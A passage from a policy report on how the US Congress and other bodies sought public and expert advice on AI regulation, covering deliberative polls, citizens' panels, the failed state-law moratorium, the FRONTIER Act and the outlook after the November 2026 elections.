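The timetable is also slow. If the director held the second forum at the end of the 18 months and took the full year to report, Congress would receive the results two and a half years after passing the law. By then the members who had asked for the advice would have faced an election. The $2 million was a single sum for a series of forums with no end date. S. 5130, the 2026 bill for a commission on human dignity, would authorise that much every year. Neither committee had to hold a hearing on the participants' report or reply to it.

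A legislature could correct most of these faults at little expense. It could recruit by random invitation, as the Danes did, add political views to the selection criteria, limit organised interests to testifying as witnesses, and require the committee to respond in writing by a fixed date. The last change would be the hardest to obtain, because members of Congress would have to impose a duty on themselves.

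The Senate referred S. 1482 to the Commerce Committee on the day Kerry introduced it, and the bill lapsed when the 111th Congress ended in January 2011. Jay Rockefeller, a West Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, chaired the committee at the time.

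## Citizen deliberation on AI policy

Congress appears never to have asked a panel of ordinary citizens for advice on AI. In 2020 a commission of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences urged members of Congress to experiment with citizens' assemblies, which usually select participants by lottery. Cities and states have since taken up the idea, Lukensmeyer (2026) reports in *Democracy in Practice*, but the national government has not, and Congress's own ways of hearing from constituents have barely changed.

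Universities have organized public deliberation on AI without Congress. *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (Zhang, 2024) describes the US Public Assembly on High Risk Artificial Intelligence, a research project, as the first national assembly on governing AI. In October 2025 Stanford University asked people to study and discuss a state AI law and then surveyed their opinions.

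### The listening-session bill

The closest bill in Congress is *H.R. 9044* (U.S. Congress, 2024), which Representative Sheila Jackson Lee, a Texas Democrat, introduced on 15 July 2024. It dealt only with federal civilian agencies' use of AI. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have held listening sessions online and around the country, and encouraged participants to hold their own and report back. Within 240 days of the bill becoming law, and then every year, the secretary would have sent Congress a report on the "attitudes, opinions, and beliefs of the American public" about these uses.

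The people at the sessions, however, would have represented organisations. The bill lists 12 groups whose "appropriate representatives" the secretary should consult, including states, tribal authorities, civil rights organisations, faith and immigrant communities, farm businesses, unions and universities. The list leaves out technology companies, which is unusual for a consultation on AI, and unaffiliated citizens. A union official can explain what members complain about but cannot tell the secretary what share of Americans agree. The secretary could have commissioned a survey, though the bill provided no money for one.

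Homeland Security was also an awkward host because it enforces immigration law, and some immigrants might have hesitated to tell its officials what they thought of the government's software.

Jackson Lee introduced the bill without co-sponsors and died four days later. The House referred it to the Oversight and Homeland Security committees, and it lapsed in January 2025. A database of AI legislation lists it under the title *Citizen Engagement on Development of Federal Civilian Agency Use of AI Act* (AGORA).

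No bill from 2025 or 2026 appears to go further. Todd Young, one of the hosts of the Senate's AI forums, co-sponsored the Artificial Intelligence Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act, which would have the commerce secretary inform Americans about AI's benefits and risks, according to FedScoop. The bill would not require officials to ask for the public's views. The commission proposed by Senators Cruz and Warnock would hear from affected members of the public as witnesses, but would not bring them together to study the subject.

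### Stanford's poll on Colorado's AI law

A deliberative poll measures what people think about a subject before and after they have studied and discussed it. James Fishkin of Stanford developed the method in 1988, and organisers have used it in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions, according to Democracy Technologies. Participants fill in a questionnaire, read background material and meet in small groups. Between these meetings, experts answer the groups' questions in sessions for everyone. Participants then fill in the questionnaire again. Unlike a consensus conference, the poll does not end in a joint report.

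*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a national discussion with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. The lab based the discussion on proposals in Colorado's 2024 law because Congress had passed no comparable law. Colorado's law covered software that makes or helps to make decisions about people, such as a program that ranks job applicants, but not generative AI. Participants discussed AI in workplaces, health care and housing; consumers' rights; and the legal duties of companies that develop or use such systems. The lab compared the results with those of control groups of 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado.

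A control group answers both questionnaires but does not deliberate. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* (Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute) describes an earlier Stanford forum that shows why a control group is needed. The share of participants in Turkey who had used AI rose from nearly 70% before the forum to 84% afterwards. Taking part may have encouraged some of them to try it, but AI use was also spreading quickly. Estimating how much of the rise would have happened anyway requires a comparison with the control group of roughly 1,000 people.

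If support for a right to appeal against an automated decision rose from 60% to 75% among participants, and from 60% to 68% in a control group, deliberation would account for about seven points of the 15-point rise, and news or advertising for much of the rest. Researchers can't separate these effects without a control group, and one of the three Stanford events that *Beyond Polarization* (2026) draws on did not have one.

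Small samples are a separate problem that a control group cannot fix. The table gives rough margins of error for the October 2025 poll, calculated as if each group were a simple random sample and opinion were evenly divided.

| | United States | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 202 | 52 |
| Control group | 273 | 67 |
| Margin of error for the participants' answers | ±7 points | ±14 points |
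| Gap between participants and control group that chance alone would rarely produce | 9 points | 18 points |

Comparing each person's answers before and after deliberation gives more precise results than these, because people's second answers are usually close to their first. Even so, the Colorado group could reliably show only large changes. The national group is big enough for an overall result but not for much detail about subgroups. If a third of its members were Republicans, the margin of error for them alone would be about 12 points.

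The control group also can't show which part of the process changed people's minds, since the participants all got the briefing, heard the experts and joined the discussion. It can't show how long the changes lasted either, unless the organisers survey everyone again months later.

### Whether legislators used it

The lab ran its poll while Colorado's politicians were still arguing about the law. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored the law, oversaw a task force to fix its problems but dropped his own amendments when few participants supported them. Two rival bills then failed in a 2025 special session, mainly over liability, and the legislature postponed the law until June 2026.

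In October 2025, the month of the Stanford poll, Colorado Governor Jared Polis called together a working group on the state's AI regulations. It met behind closed doors, often with business and technology groups on one side of the argument, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*. KUNC's *AI policy group makes recommendations* reported the group's proposals in March 2026. The legislature then passed Senate Bill 26-189, which regulates automated systems used in important decisions (Vivek, *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

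The new law repealed the one that the Stanford participants had studied. The poll appears to have had no formal place in the process, perhaps because the governor needed companies and their critics to agree to stop fighting, and only the people in the working group could give him that agreement. A deliberative poll can show that most informed citizens want a right of appeal, but trade associations can still object.

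The public has since had another chance to comment, when Colorado's justice department sought outside views before writing rules under the new law. *FPF Submits Comments to Inform Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Rulemaking* (Future of Privacy Forum) describes one organisation's reply in July 2026.

Members of Congress had more contact with the Stanford researchers than with the poll. On 9 December 2025 the lab held a symposium in Washington with Pepperdine University and the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford. About 50 people attended, including company representatives and two California members of the House, Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ro Khanna. The day began with surveys of attitudes to AI and to ways of regulating it, according to Pepperdine School of Public Policy's *SPP Partners with Stanford, Hoover Institution on Future of AI Policy*.

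The two members later answered questions about whether the states or the federal government should regulate AI. Obernolte wanted existing regulators to handle AI in their own sectors, while Khanna said that Americans distrust AI more than people in other countries do. Neither host's account of the day mentions the October poll, so there is no sign that it affected what either man proposed. Obernolte published his draft to override state AI laws six months later.

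### Panels abroad

Belgium's government convened a citizens' panel on AI in 2024, while the country held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union. It sent out 16,200 invitations and chose 60 people at random, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit*. The first session took place on the weekend of 24 and 25 February, according to Agence Europe's *Belgian Presidency of EU inaugurates a citizens' panel on artificial intelligence* (2024). The foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, notes that it had already run a citizens' panel in 2021, in which 50 Belgians discussed citizens' involvement in the EU.

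Members of the panel discussed the broad question of what AI meant to them and what they expected from the EU over the next five years, according to *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by Missions Publiques, one of the organisers. Belgian FPS Foreign Affairs' *Citizen's panel on AI issues* summarises the nine key messages in their report as a call for AI that is responsible, ambitious and beneficial to everyone. Few politicians would disagree with these aims, but they are too general to give much guidance for drafting a law. Missions Publiques also surveyed the members' attitudes to AI and democracy before and after the panel.

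The more useful finding was that the citizens' worries differed from those the EU had legislated on. According to the Press Club Brussels Europe, they were particularly concerned about AI's effects on the environment and about deepfakes, and thought EU policy covered both too little. The panel could not influence the EU's AI Act, because negotiators had settled its main text in December 2023, two months before the panel first met. But the government had asked the panel about the EU's next term, and pointing out gaps in existing law was reasonable advice for that.

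The official response seems to have been polite but limited. The organisers passed the conclusions to European officials, and a speech defending the AI Act, reposted by Kurzy.cz, ended by praising the panel's "concrete report". No one had to accept or reject the nine messages. In May 2024 the federal government also gained a standing advisory committee on AI, according to OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*. Its members come from public authorities, universities, regulators and industry, and it has no seats for ordinary citizens.

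EPFL, a Swiss university, held a citizens' assembly on AI in 2025 for the French-speaking part of the country. The assembly met in person for four full days and wrote proposals for political authorities and the wider community. The EPFL AI Center first surveyed residents of the region, so legislators can compare the proposals with residents' views before any briefing. No parliament had asked for the advice, though, and the center considers informing the public about AI part of its mission.

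*Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a workshop on AI regulation held in Taiwan in December 2024. The organisers of vTaiwan, a public consultation project, used an online survey to find the five statements that divided people most, and participants then discussed them. Only 30% changed their opinion on whether the market should deal with AI's effects on industry, and opinions on that statement stayed polarised. This result can be as useful to a legislature as an agreement, because it suggests that more discussion would not settle the argument over markets.

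### Ordinary polls and informed opinion

Polls reach more people than a panel does, and they show that Americans are uneasy about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, found that 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. A month earlier, half of the voters in a poll reported in *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) had said AI was moving too fast. Opinion may have shifted in between, but the October poll also covered all adults, while the earlier one covered voters.

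A legislator cannot tell from either figure which policies the public wants. A person who thinks AI is developing too fast may want a pause in training new models, licences for developers, or only more protection for children. Frazier (2026) argues in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only broad indications of how the public would judge different proposals. Many respondents also know little about AI. In an August 2025 survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025), 31% of adults, and 46% of independents, said they had read or heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI.

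The Maryland researchers try to deal with this by briefing people before asking for their opinions. According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, each of the 1,202 respondents received background information and arguments for and against each proposal, all checked by experts from both sides. After the briefing, 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats wanted the United States to work towards an international treaty on one of the AI questions. The respondents came from opt-in online panels and did not talk to one another, so the survey falls short of a deliberative poll, but it took each person far less time.

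In an earlier survey of this type, Voice of the People (2024) presented a proposal from a bill in Congress, the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, by Representative Yvette Clarke and Senator Ron Wyden, both Democrats. The proposal would require companies to test AI programs before using them for decisions that significantly affect people. Respondents were given an argument that such programs could harm millions, and 86% found it convincing, including 86% of Republicans and 89% of Democrats. Support for the bill may differ from this figure, because people can find opposing arguments convincing too.

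Wording matters more in an ordinary poll than in a deliberative one, because respondents hear no opposing arguments. The Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, found that 75% of adults wanted companies to prove that the AI they use for decisions on jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate. Such discrimination was also a central concern of Colorado's law, but the poll question did not mention what the proof would cost or who would check it. Stanford's participants had to consider the duties of both developers and users of AI, so their support or opposition is more useful to someone drafting a bill.

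Deliberated opinions also have a weakness, because hardly anyone holds them. Members of Congress answer to voters who have not spent a weekend with a briefing, and a member who supported an unpopular proposal because 202 informed participants favored it would still have to explain that support at home. Beyond the public demand for action that a poll can show, a deliberation can suggest which remedies people will still accept once they have heard the objections.

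Participants' approval of the process could also be mistaken for a change in their views on policy. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes online discussions of how AI assistants should answer difficult questions. The share of participants who thought the public had useful insights rose after every discussion in which the researchers asked about this. But participants may have been inclined to think so because they had just spent time offering their own insights.

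### Cost, speed, framing and mandate

Cost discourages governments from holding citizen deliberations. Singapore held a few 50-person panels after 2019 and then gave them up, according to Noveck, who thinks public participation has usually been too expensive and slow to last. The 2023 researchers' process took two weeks and cost about $10,000 for more than 1,500 participants, according to The Living Library. That is less than $7 each, while the organisers of the 2008 nanotechnology forum paid people $500. Participants in the cheaper process probably gave the subject less thought.

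Software may narrow the difference. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) found that people on Stanford's online platform rated discussions with an AI moderator as highly as those with a human one on several measures, including whether the group had considered opposing arguments. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that AI can summarise the contributions of tens of thousands of people without losing minority views, which would help because most panels are small.

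Some evidence for deliberation, such as findings that moderated discussion makes opinion less polarised, comes from people meeting in person. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* notes this and suggests online methods as a cheaper way to involve more people. When California consulted residents online after the 2025 Los Angeles fires, people without reliable internet access were under-represented. Lukensmeyer reports that residents could comment in eight languages, but that nobody translated the comments for speakers of the other seven.

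Slowness is a weaker objection to a citizens' panel than to an advisory commission. A citizens' assembly in Fort Collins, Colorado, needed 30 hours over two weekends to agree on a plan for a disputed stadium site. Recruiting participants and preparing a balanced briefing takes longer, and a briefing on AI can be out of date by the time the panel meets. Congress could shorten the delay by keeping a contractor ready to recruit participants. It could also make briefings less likely to go out of date by choosing subjects such as liability or appeals, which change less from one model to the next.

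Framing is harder to solve, because whoever chooses the question limits the answers. In *Let the Public Govern AI*, Siu (2025) objects that small groups inside AI companies decide in private how their systems behave. Siu helps run the Stanford lab, which has worked with those companies. It brought in Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft for a forum on AI agents in November 2025, according to Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. Companies already building agents have more reason to ask how an agent should behave than whether anyone should build one.

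Organisers can limit this influence in several ways. The terms of an earlier poll on the metaverse (shared virtual worlds) included an advance commitment to allow publication whatever the results, according to Democracy Technologies. In Fort Collins, a separate committee of 12 residents decided which background materials the assembly's 20 members should receive. Congress could adapt its rule on minority witnesses, giving each party the right to add a fixed number of pages and one expert to the briefing.

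For a legislature, the most serious objection is the panel's lack of a mandate, since nobody elected it. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, propose a citizens' assembly on how fast the most advanced AI should develop, independent of both AI companies and national governments. They argue that rival companies and countries would slow down if each could trust the others to do so. Outside evaluators could check this, but evaluators brought in by the companies and applying the companies' own risk limits would not reassure a competitor or a foreign government. An independent assembly might be more credible to all sides, but it would have no power to make Washington or Beijing act on its decisions.

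The Fort Collins council commissioned a citizens' assembly and chose its members by lottery. When opponents of the assembly's plan collected enough signatures to put their own on the ballot, the council added the assembly's plan as an alternative, and voters backed it. The United States has no national referendum, so Congress could not do the same for an AI law. A committee could instead commission a panel and agree beforehand to hold a hearing on its report and vote on its main recommendations, which no committee has yet done for AI.

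## What Congress did with the advice on AI

By the end of 2024, Congress had received more advice on AI than it could easily use. The House task force had made 89 recommendations, and Richards (2024), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, counted more than 80 in the Senate roadmap. For most of them, it is hard to check whether Congress followed the advice. The senators often encouraged a committee to "consider" or "explore" a subject, which a committee can do without leaving a record. The eight recommendations in the table are specific enough to compare with a bill.

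| Recommendation | Who made it | Matching bill | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act against intimate deepfakes | Senators and House task force | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Law since May 2025 |
| Define artificial general intelligence and prepare a policy for it | Senators | Section 1535 of the 2026 defence act | Law since December 2025, for the military only |
| Authorise the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power and data | Senators | CREATE AI Act (S. 2714), then part of H.R. 8516 | First bill lapsed, second not passed |
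| Offer prizes for solving major problems with AI | Senators | S. 4236, then S. 3809 | First bill lapsed, second not passed |
| Measure automation's effect on jobs | Senators | S. 2138; S. 3339 has similar aims | First bill lapsed, second not passed |
| Pass a comprehensive privacy law | Senators | SECURE Data Act | Introduced in April 2026, not passed |
| Regulate AI systems according to their capabilities | Senators | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), in part | Not passed, under revision |
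| Study the federal and state laws that affect AI | House task force | None | House voted to bar state AI laws instead |

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group named S. 2714, S. 4236 and S. 2138 in its roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* lists the sponsors, contents and committees of the later bills.

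### The two that became law

Besides its criminal penalties, the TAKE IT DOWN Act gives websites 48 hours to remove intimate images once a victim asks. The roadmap could have prompted the bill, which Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced a month later, in June 2024, but members of Congress were already working on the problem. Representative Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, had introduced a bill on intimate deepfakes in May 2023, four months before the first forum. Cruz also credited his bill to the case of a Texas teenager whose classmate had made fake nude pictures of her.

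The House task force cannot have produced the Act, because the Senate passed the first version two weeks before the task force published its report. That version lapsed, and Cruz and Klobuchar reintroduced the bill in January 2025.

Section 1535 of the defence act is a more likely case of advice leading to a law. It set up the Pentagon's steering committee on the future of AI, whose subjects include systems that might reach artificial general intelligence. Congress passed it 19 months after the four senators, in their roadmap, asked committees to define that term and assess the risks. But no sponsor appears to have credited the roadmap, and the senators had not limited their request to the military. The provision also passed as part of the annual defence act, the route that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had used.

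### Bills that were older than the advice

Three of the four forum hosts, Martin Heinrich, Todd Young and Mike Rounds, introduced the CREATE AI Act in July 2023, two months before the first forum, and later recommended their own bill in the roadmap. The Workforce DATA Act, S. 2138, has a lower number, so it is older still. The forums therefore cannot have produced these bills, though they may have attracted new supporters for them.

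The prize bill, S. 4236, was introduced after the forums and two weeks before the roadmap, so the forum speakers may have influenced it. Senator Cory Booker has since introduced a new version. At least one competition would have to be for a breakthrough in detecting or treating cancer, with a prize of $10 million or more.

The research resource should have been among the easiest proposals to pass, since it had sponsors from both parties and Richards listed it first among the recommendations that matched the Chamber's own. Ted Lieu, who co-chaired the House task force, has included it in a much broader bill, H.R. 8516, which also covers whistleblowers, government purchasing, deepfakes and tax credits for staff training. The House referred that bill to seven committees.

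Congress is also far from the roadmap's spending target. Lieu's bill would authorise $300 million a year for the Energy Department's AI research, which is less than 1% of the $32 billion the senators wanted, though their figure covered all federal spending on non-defence AI. Congress doesn't appear to have passed the emergency funding they asked for.

The newer bill, S. 3339 by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, goes further on jobs than the one the senators praised. It would authorise $53.5 million over five years for better data and forecasts, and require employers to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff.

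The FRONTIER Act matches the roadmap only in part. The senators wanted rules based on what a system can do, but the bill's main threshold is the computing power used to train it. The difference is smaller than it looks, because the senators had accepted proxy measures where tests could not measure capabilities directly.

### The attempt to bar state AI laws

The House task force said that overriding state laws has complicated legal effects, and recommended that Congress first commission a study of the federal and state rules that apply to AI. Five months later, the House voted to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years.

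The order of events left little room for advice on the moratorium. The Energy and Commerce Committee wrote it and approved it on 14 May 2025 as part of a long budget bill. A week later one of its subcommittees held the hearing on AI regulation at which the R Street Institute's analyst argued for suspending state laws. The House passed the whole bill the next day.

Supporters had reason to use a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, without the 60 votes it usually takes to end debate. Each provision in such a bill must affect the budget, so the moratorium's Senate supporters tied it to federal grants for broadband. Forty state attorneys general from both parties sent Congress an unsolicited letter opposing the moratorium in May, and 17 Republican governors did the same in June.

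On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates the opposition to overriding state laws, since even Cruz, who had led the effort to keep the moratorium, voted to remove it. He had agreed on a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, but the provision was lost once she withdrew from the deal.

Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that by November Republicans were again circulating language to block enforcement of state AI laws. According to Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, the White House tried to put the ban into a defence bill and, when that failed, ordered the Justice Department to act against states that had passed AI protections. Lori Trahan is a party to this dispute because she co-wrote the June draft. She argues that the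 ban would have erased California's and New York's laws on advanced AI before they took effect, and prevented Illinois from requiring annual independent audits of the leading AI companies.

### The White House framework of March 2026

The order to the Justice Department was Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025. It also directed White House advisers to draft a recommendation to Congress for a national AI policy that would override conflicting state laws. The White House published its framework in March 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* describes the framework as focused on overriding state regulation, with support for some targeted federal measures.

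The main conclusion was therefore decided before the framework was drafted. The administration had invited public comments on its AI Action Plan a year earlier, but it does not appear to have done so for the framework. Congress was free to ignore the framework.

The dispute grew partly because states were so active. According to the Council, their legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, ranging from simple disclosure rules to bans on new data centres. Companies that operate nationally can reasonably complain about having to follow dozens of different rules. But Congress has offered very little to replace those rules, so an override alone would remove protections.

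### The June draft and what followed

Jay Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft would override state laws for three years and, in return, impose federal duties on developers, including audits every six months of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft was made public before it was introduced, but only after the two sponsors had made their deal.

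The July version, the FRONTIER Act, has duties that increase with the developer's size. One sponsor, Florida Republican Scott Franklin, said it dealt with only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The sponsors still wanted a uniform national standard, but only on the subjects the bill covers.

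Over 14 months, supporters of an override went from asking states to give up nearly all their AI laws for ten years to asking for permanent control of a few subjects. They made concessions each time because they lacked the votes for more.

### The Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, and an executive order of the same day directed federal agencies to use the term, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. Reuters reported the first deadlines in early December. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The administration's task force is due to set minimum standards for their internal controls by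 the end of January 2027.

The Accord needed no hearing, comment period or vote. The companies that will have to meet its standards were parties to it, while unions, state governments and the public had no equivalent role. The consultation was narrower than in any of the nine forums, which included both company representatives and their critics.

The argument for the Accord is that it is faster. Americans for Responsible Innovation had warned that the FRONTIER Act's auditors would take years to get established, while companies under the Accord are supposed to have theirs within about three months. What auditors hired that quickly can examine will depend on standards that the task force has not yet published.

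A voluntary agreement cannot override a state law, so the Accord does not settle the main dispute in Congress. A company can also withdraw from it, and a future president can drop it. Congress could write the commitments into law, and the companies would find it awkward to oppose duties they had already accepted.

### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won control of both chambers on 3 November. The Associated Press counted at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts that had changed hands (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). The next morning, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives.

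From January 2027 Democrats will chair every committee and decide which AI bills get a hearing or a vote. The FRONTIER Act will have lapsed, and Trahan will be in the majority and Obernolte in the minority. She is already rewriting the bill to reflect months of feedback and new risks, including AI systems that improve themselves. Her version would:

- give independent evaluators a permanent place inside the largest AI companies
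- make developers report near misses as well as serious incidents
- let the government order specific corrections, or pause a model, when a developer fails to reduce a catastrophic risk

Hashim expects Congress to pass something stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first months of 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models and a narrower override of state laws. With 56 senators, Democrats would need only four Republicans to end debate. The president is a bigger obstacle because, as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, he keeps his veto. On Hashim's numbers, overriding a veto would take every Democrat plus 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives.

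Hashim thinks Trump might sign such a bill, because he hates losing and AI companies have begun to soften their opposition, but this is a guess about how Trump would react to a defeat. There may also be little time to find out. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht advised people who want an AI law to prepare for the period just after the midterms and finish before the presidential primaries begin.

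### Why so little passed

**Party division.** Republicans and Democrats disagree about AI rules. House Democrats' commission on AI rejected the June draft within hours, although a Democrat had co-written it. But the parties have been less divided on particular bills. The House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act by 409 votes to 2, and all but one senator voted to drop the moratorium. Republicans also disagree with one another about state laws. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* notes that Trump's order against state AI laws defied voters in states as different as California and South Dakota.

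Party control may matter more than party disagreement because majority leaders set the floor schedule. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That same week, the House was about to leave for a recess lasting until early November. Some Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to keep members in Washington until they had passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). The Democrats were facing an election and risked nothing by asking.

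The dispute over state laws explains the failure of broad AI bills better than party division does. Republican leaders and the White House have wanted almost any general bill to override state laws, and many Democrats will not accept that without strong federal rules. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* describes the difficulty of a compromise. Everyone accepts some exceptions to the override, such as child safety, but Democrats want more, and each added exception is likely to lose Republican votes. The article argues against such a deal, so its author had reason to describe one as nearly impossible. Negotiations since 2025 have mostly followed this pattern, though Obernolte and Trahan did reach an agreement.

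The explanation fails for narrower bills, such as those for AI research prizes, better job statistics and a shared computing resource. These do not require overriding state law, yet Congress has not passed them either. They probably lacked something else, such as money, floor time or an influential sponsor.

AI companies and investors have spent heavily on elections. Urwin (2025) reported in *The 2026 Midterms Could Decide AI’s Future* that OpenAI, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were funding groups to elect opponents of strict regulation. One network, Leading the Future, has received money from Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, among others, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*. Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress, accused these donors of pushing "for nothing to happen", though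 he was not a neutral judge because they were targeting him.

The spending shows that the companies wanted influence, but the evidence that they got it is weaker. They lost the vote on the moratorium, and the research resource has stalled despite the Chamber's support. In November, Leading the Future lost the only competitive race it had entered, according to Hashim. Fear of such groups could still have discouraged members from proposing strict bills before the elections, and that effect would leave little trace in the record. Hashim expects members to be less afraid of them now. If so, bills in 2027 should be stricter, even those from the same sponsors.

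AI changes quickly enough to make a draft out of date. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors produced one text in June and another in July, and Trahan was rewriting it again by December, partly because some risks had become more pressing. But social media developed more slowly, and Congress never passed meaningful rules for it either. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises a column by the technology journalist Casey Newton, who points out that this left judges and juries to do most of the regulating. Newton takes this as a warning for Democrats, because AI is moving faster and the stakes are higher. It also suggests that Congress would not have acted on AI just because the technology moved more slowly. Privacy is a similar case, since the arguments over data collection and the right to sue have changed little in years.

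No committee had to consider the roadmap or the House report. Reason's *Senate's AI Roadmap Released* called the roadmap a wish list of issues for committees to address when they took up AI. When the House report came out, Obernolte did not yet know what would happen to the task force, according to NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations*. Nobody was assigned to check which recommendations Congress followed.

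This explains why the advice was easy to forget, but not why some other advice succeeded. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence could not bind Congress either, yet legislators put some of its ready-drafted proposals into defence acts. The House task force supplied draft legislation less directly, through its two leaders, who went on to write bills of their own. Trahan is now revising Obernolte's bill for the next Congress.
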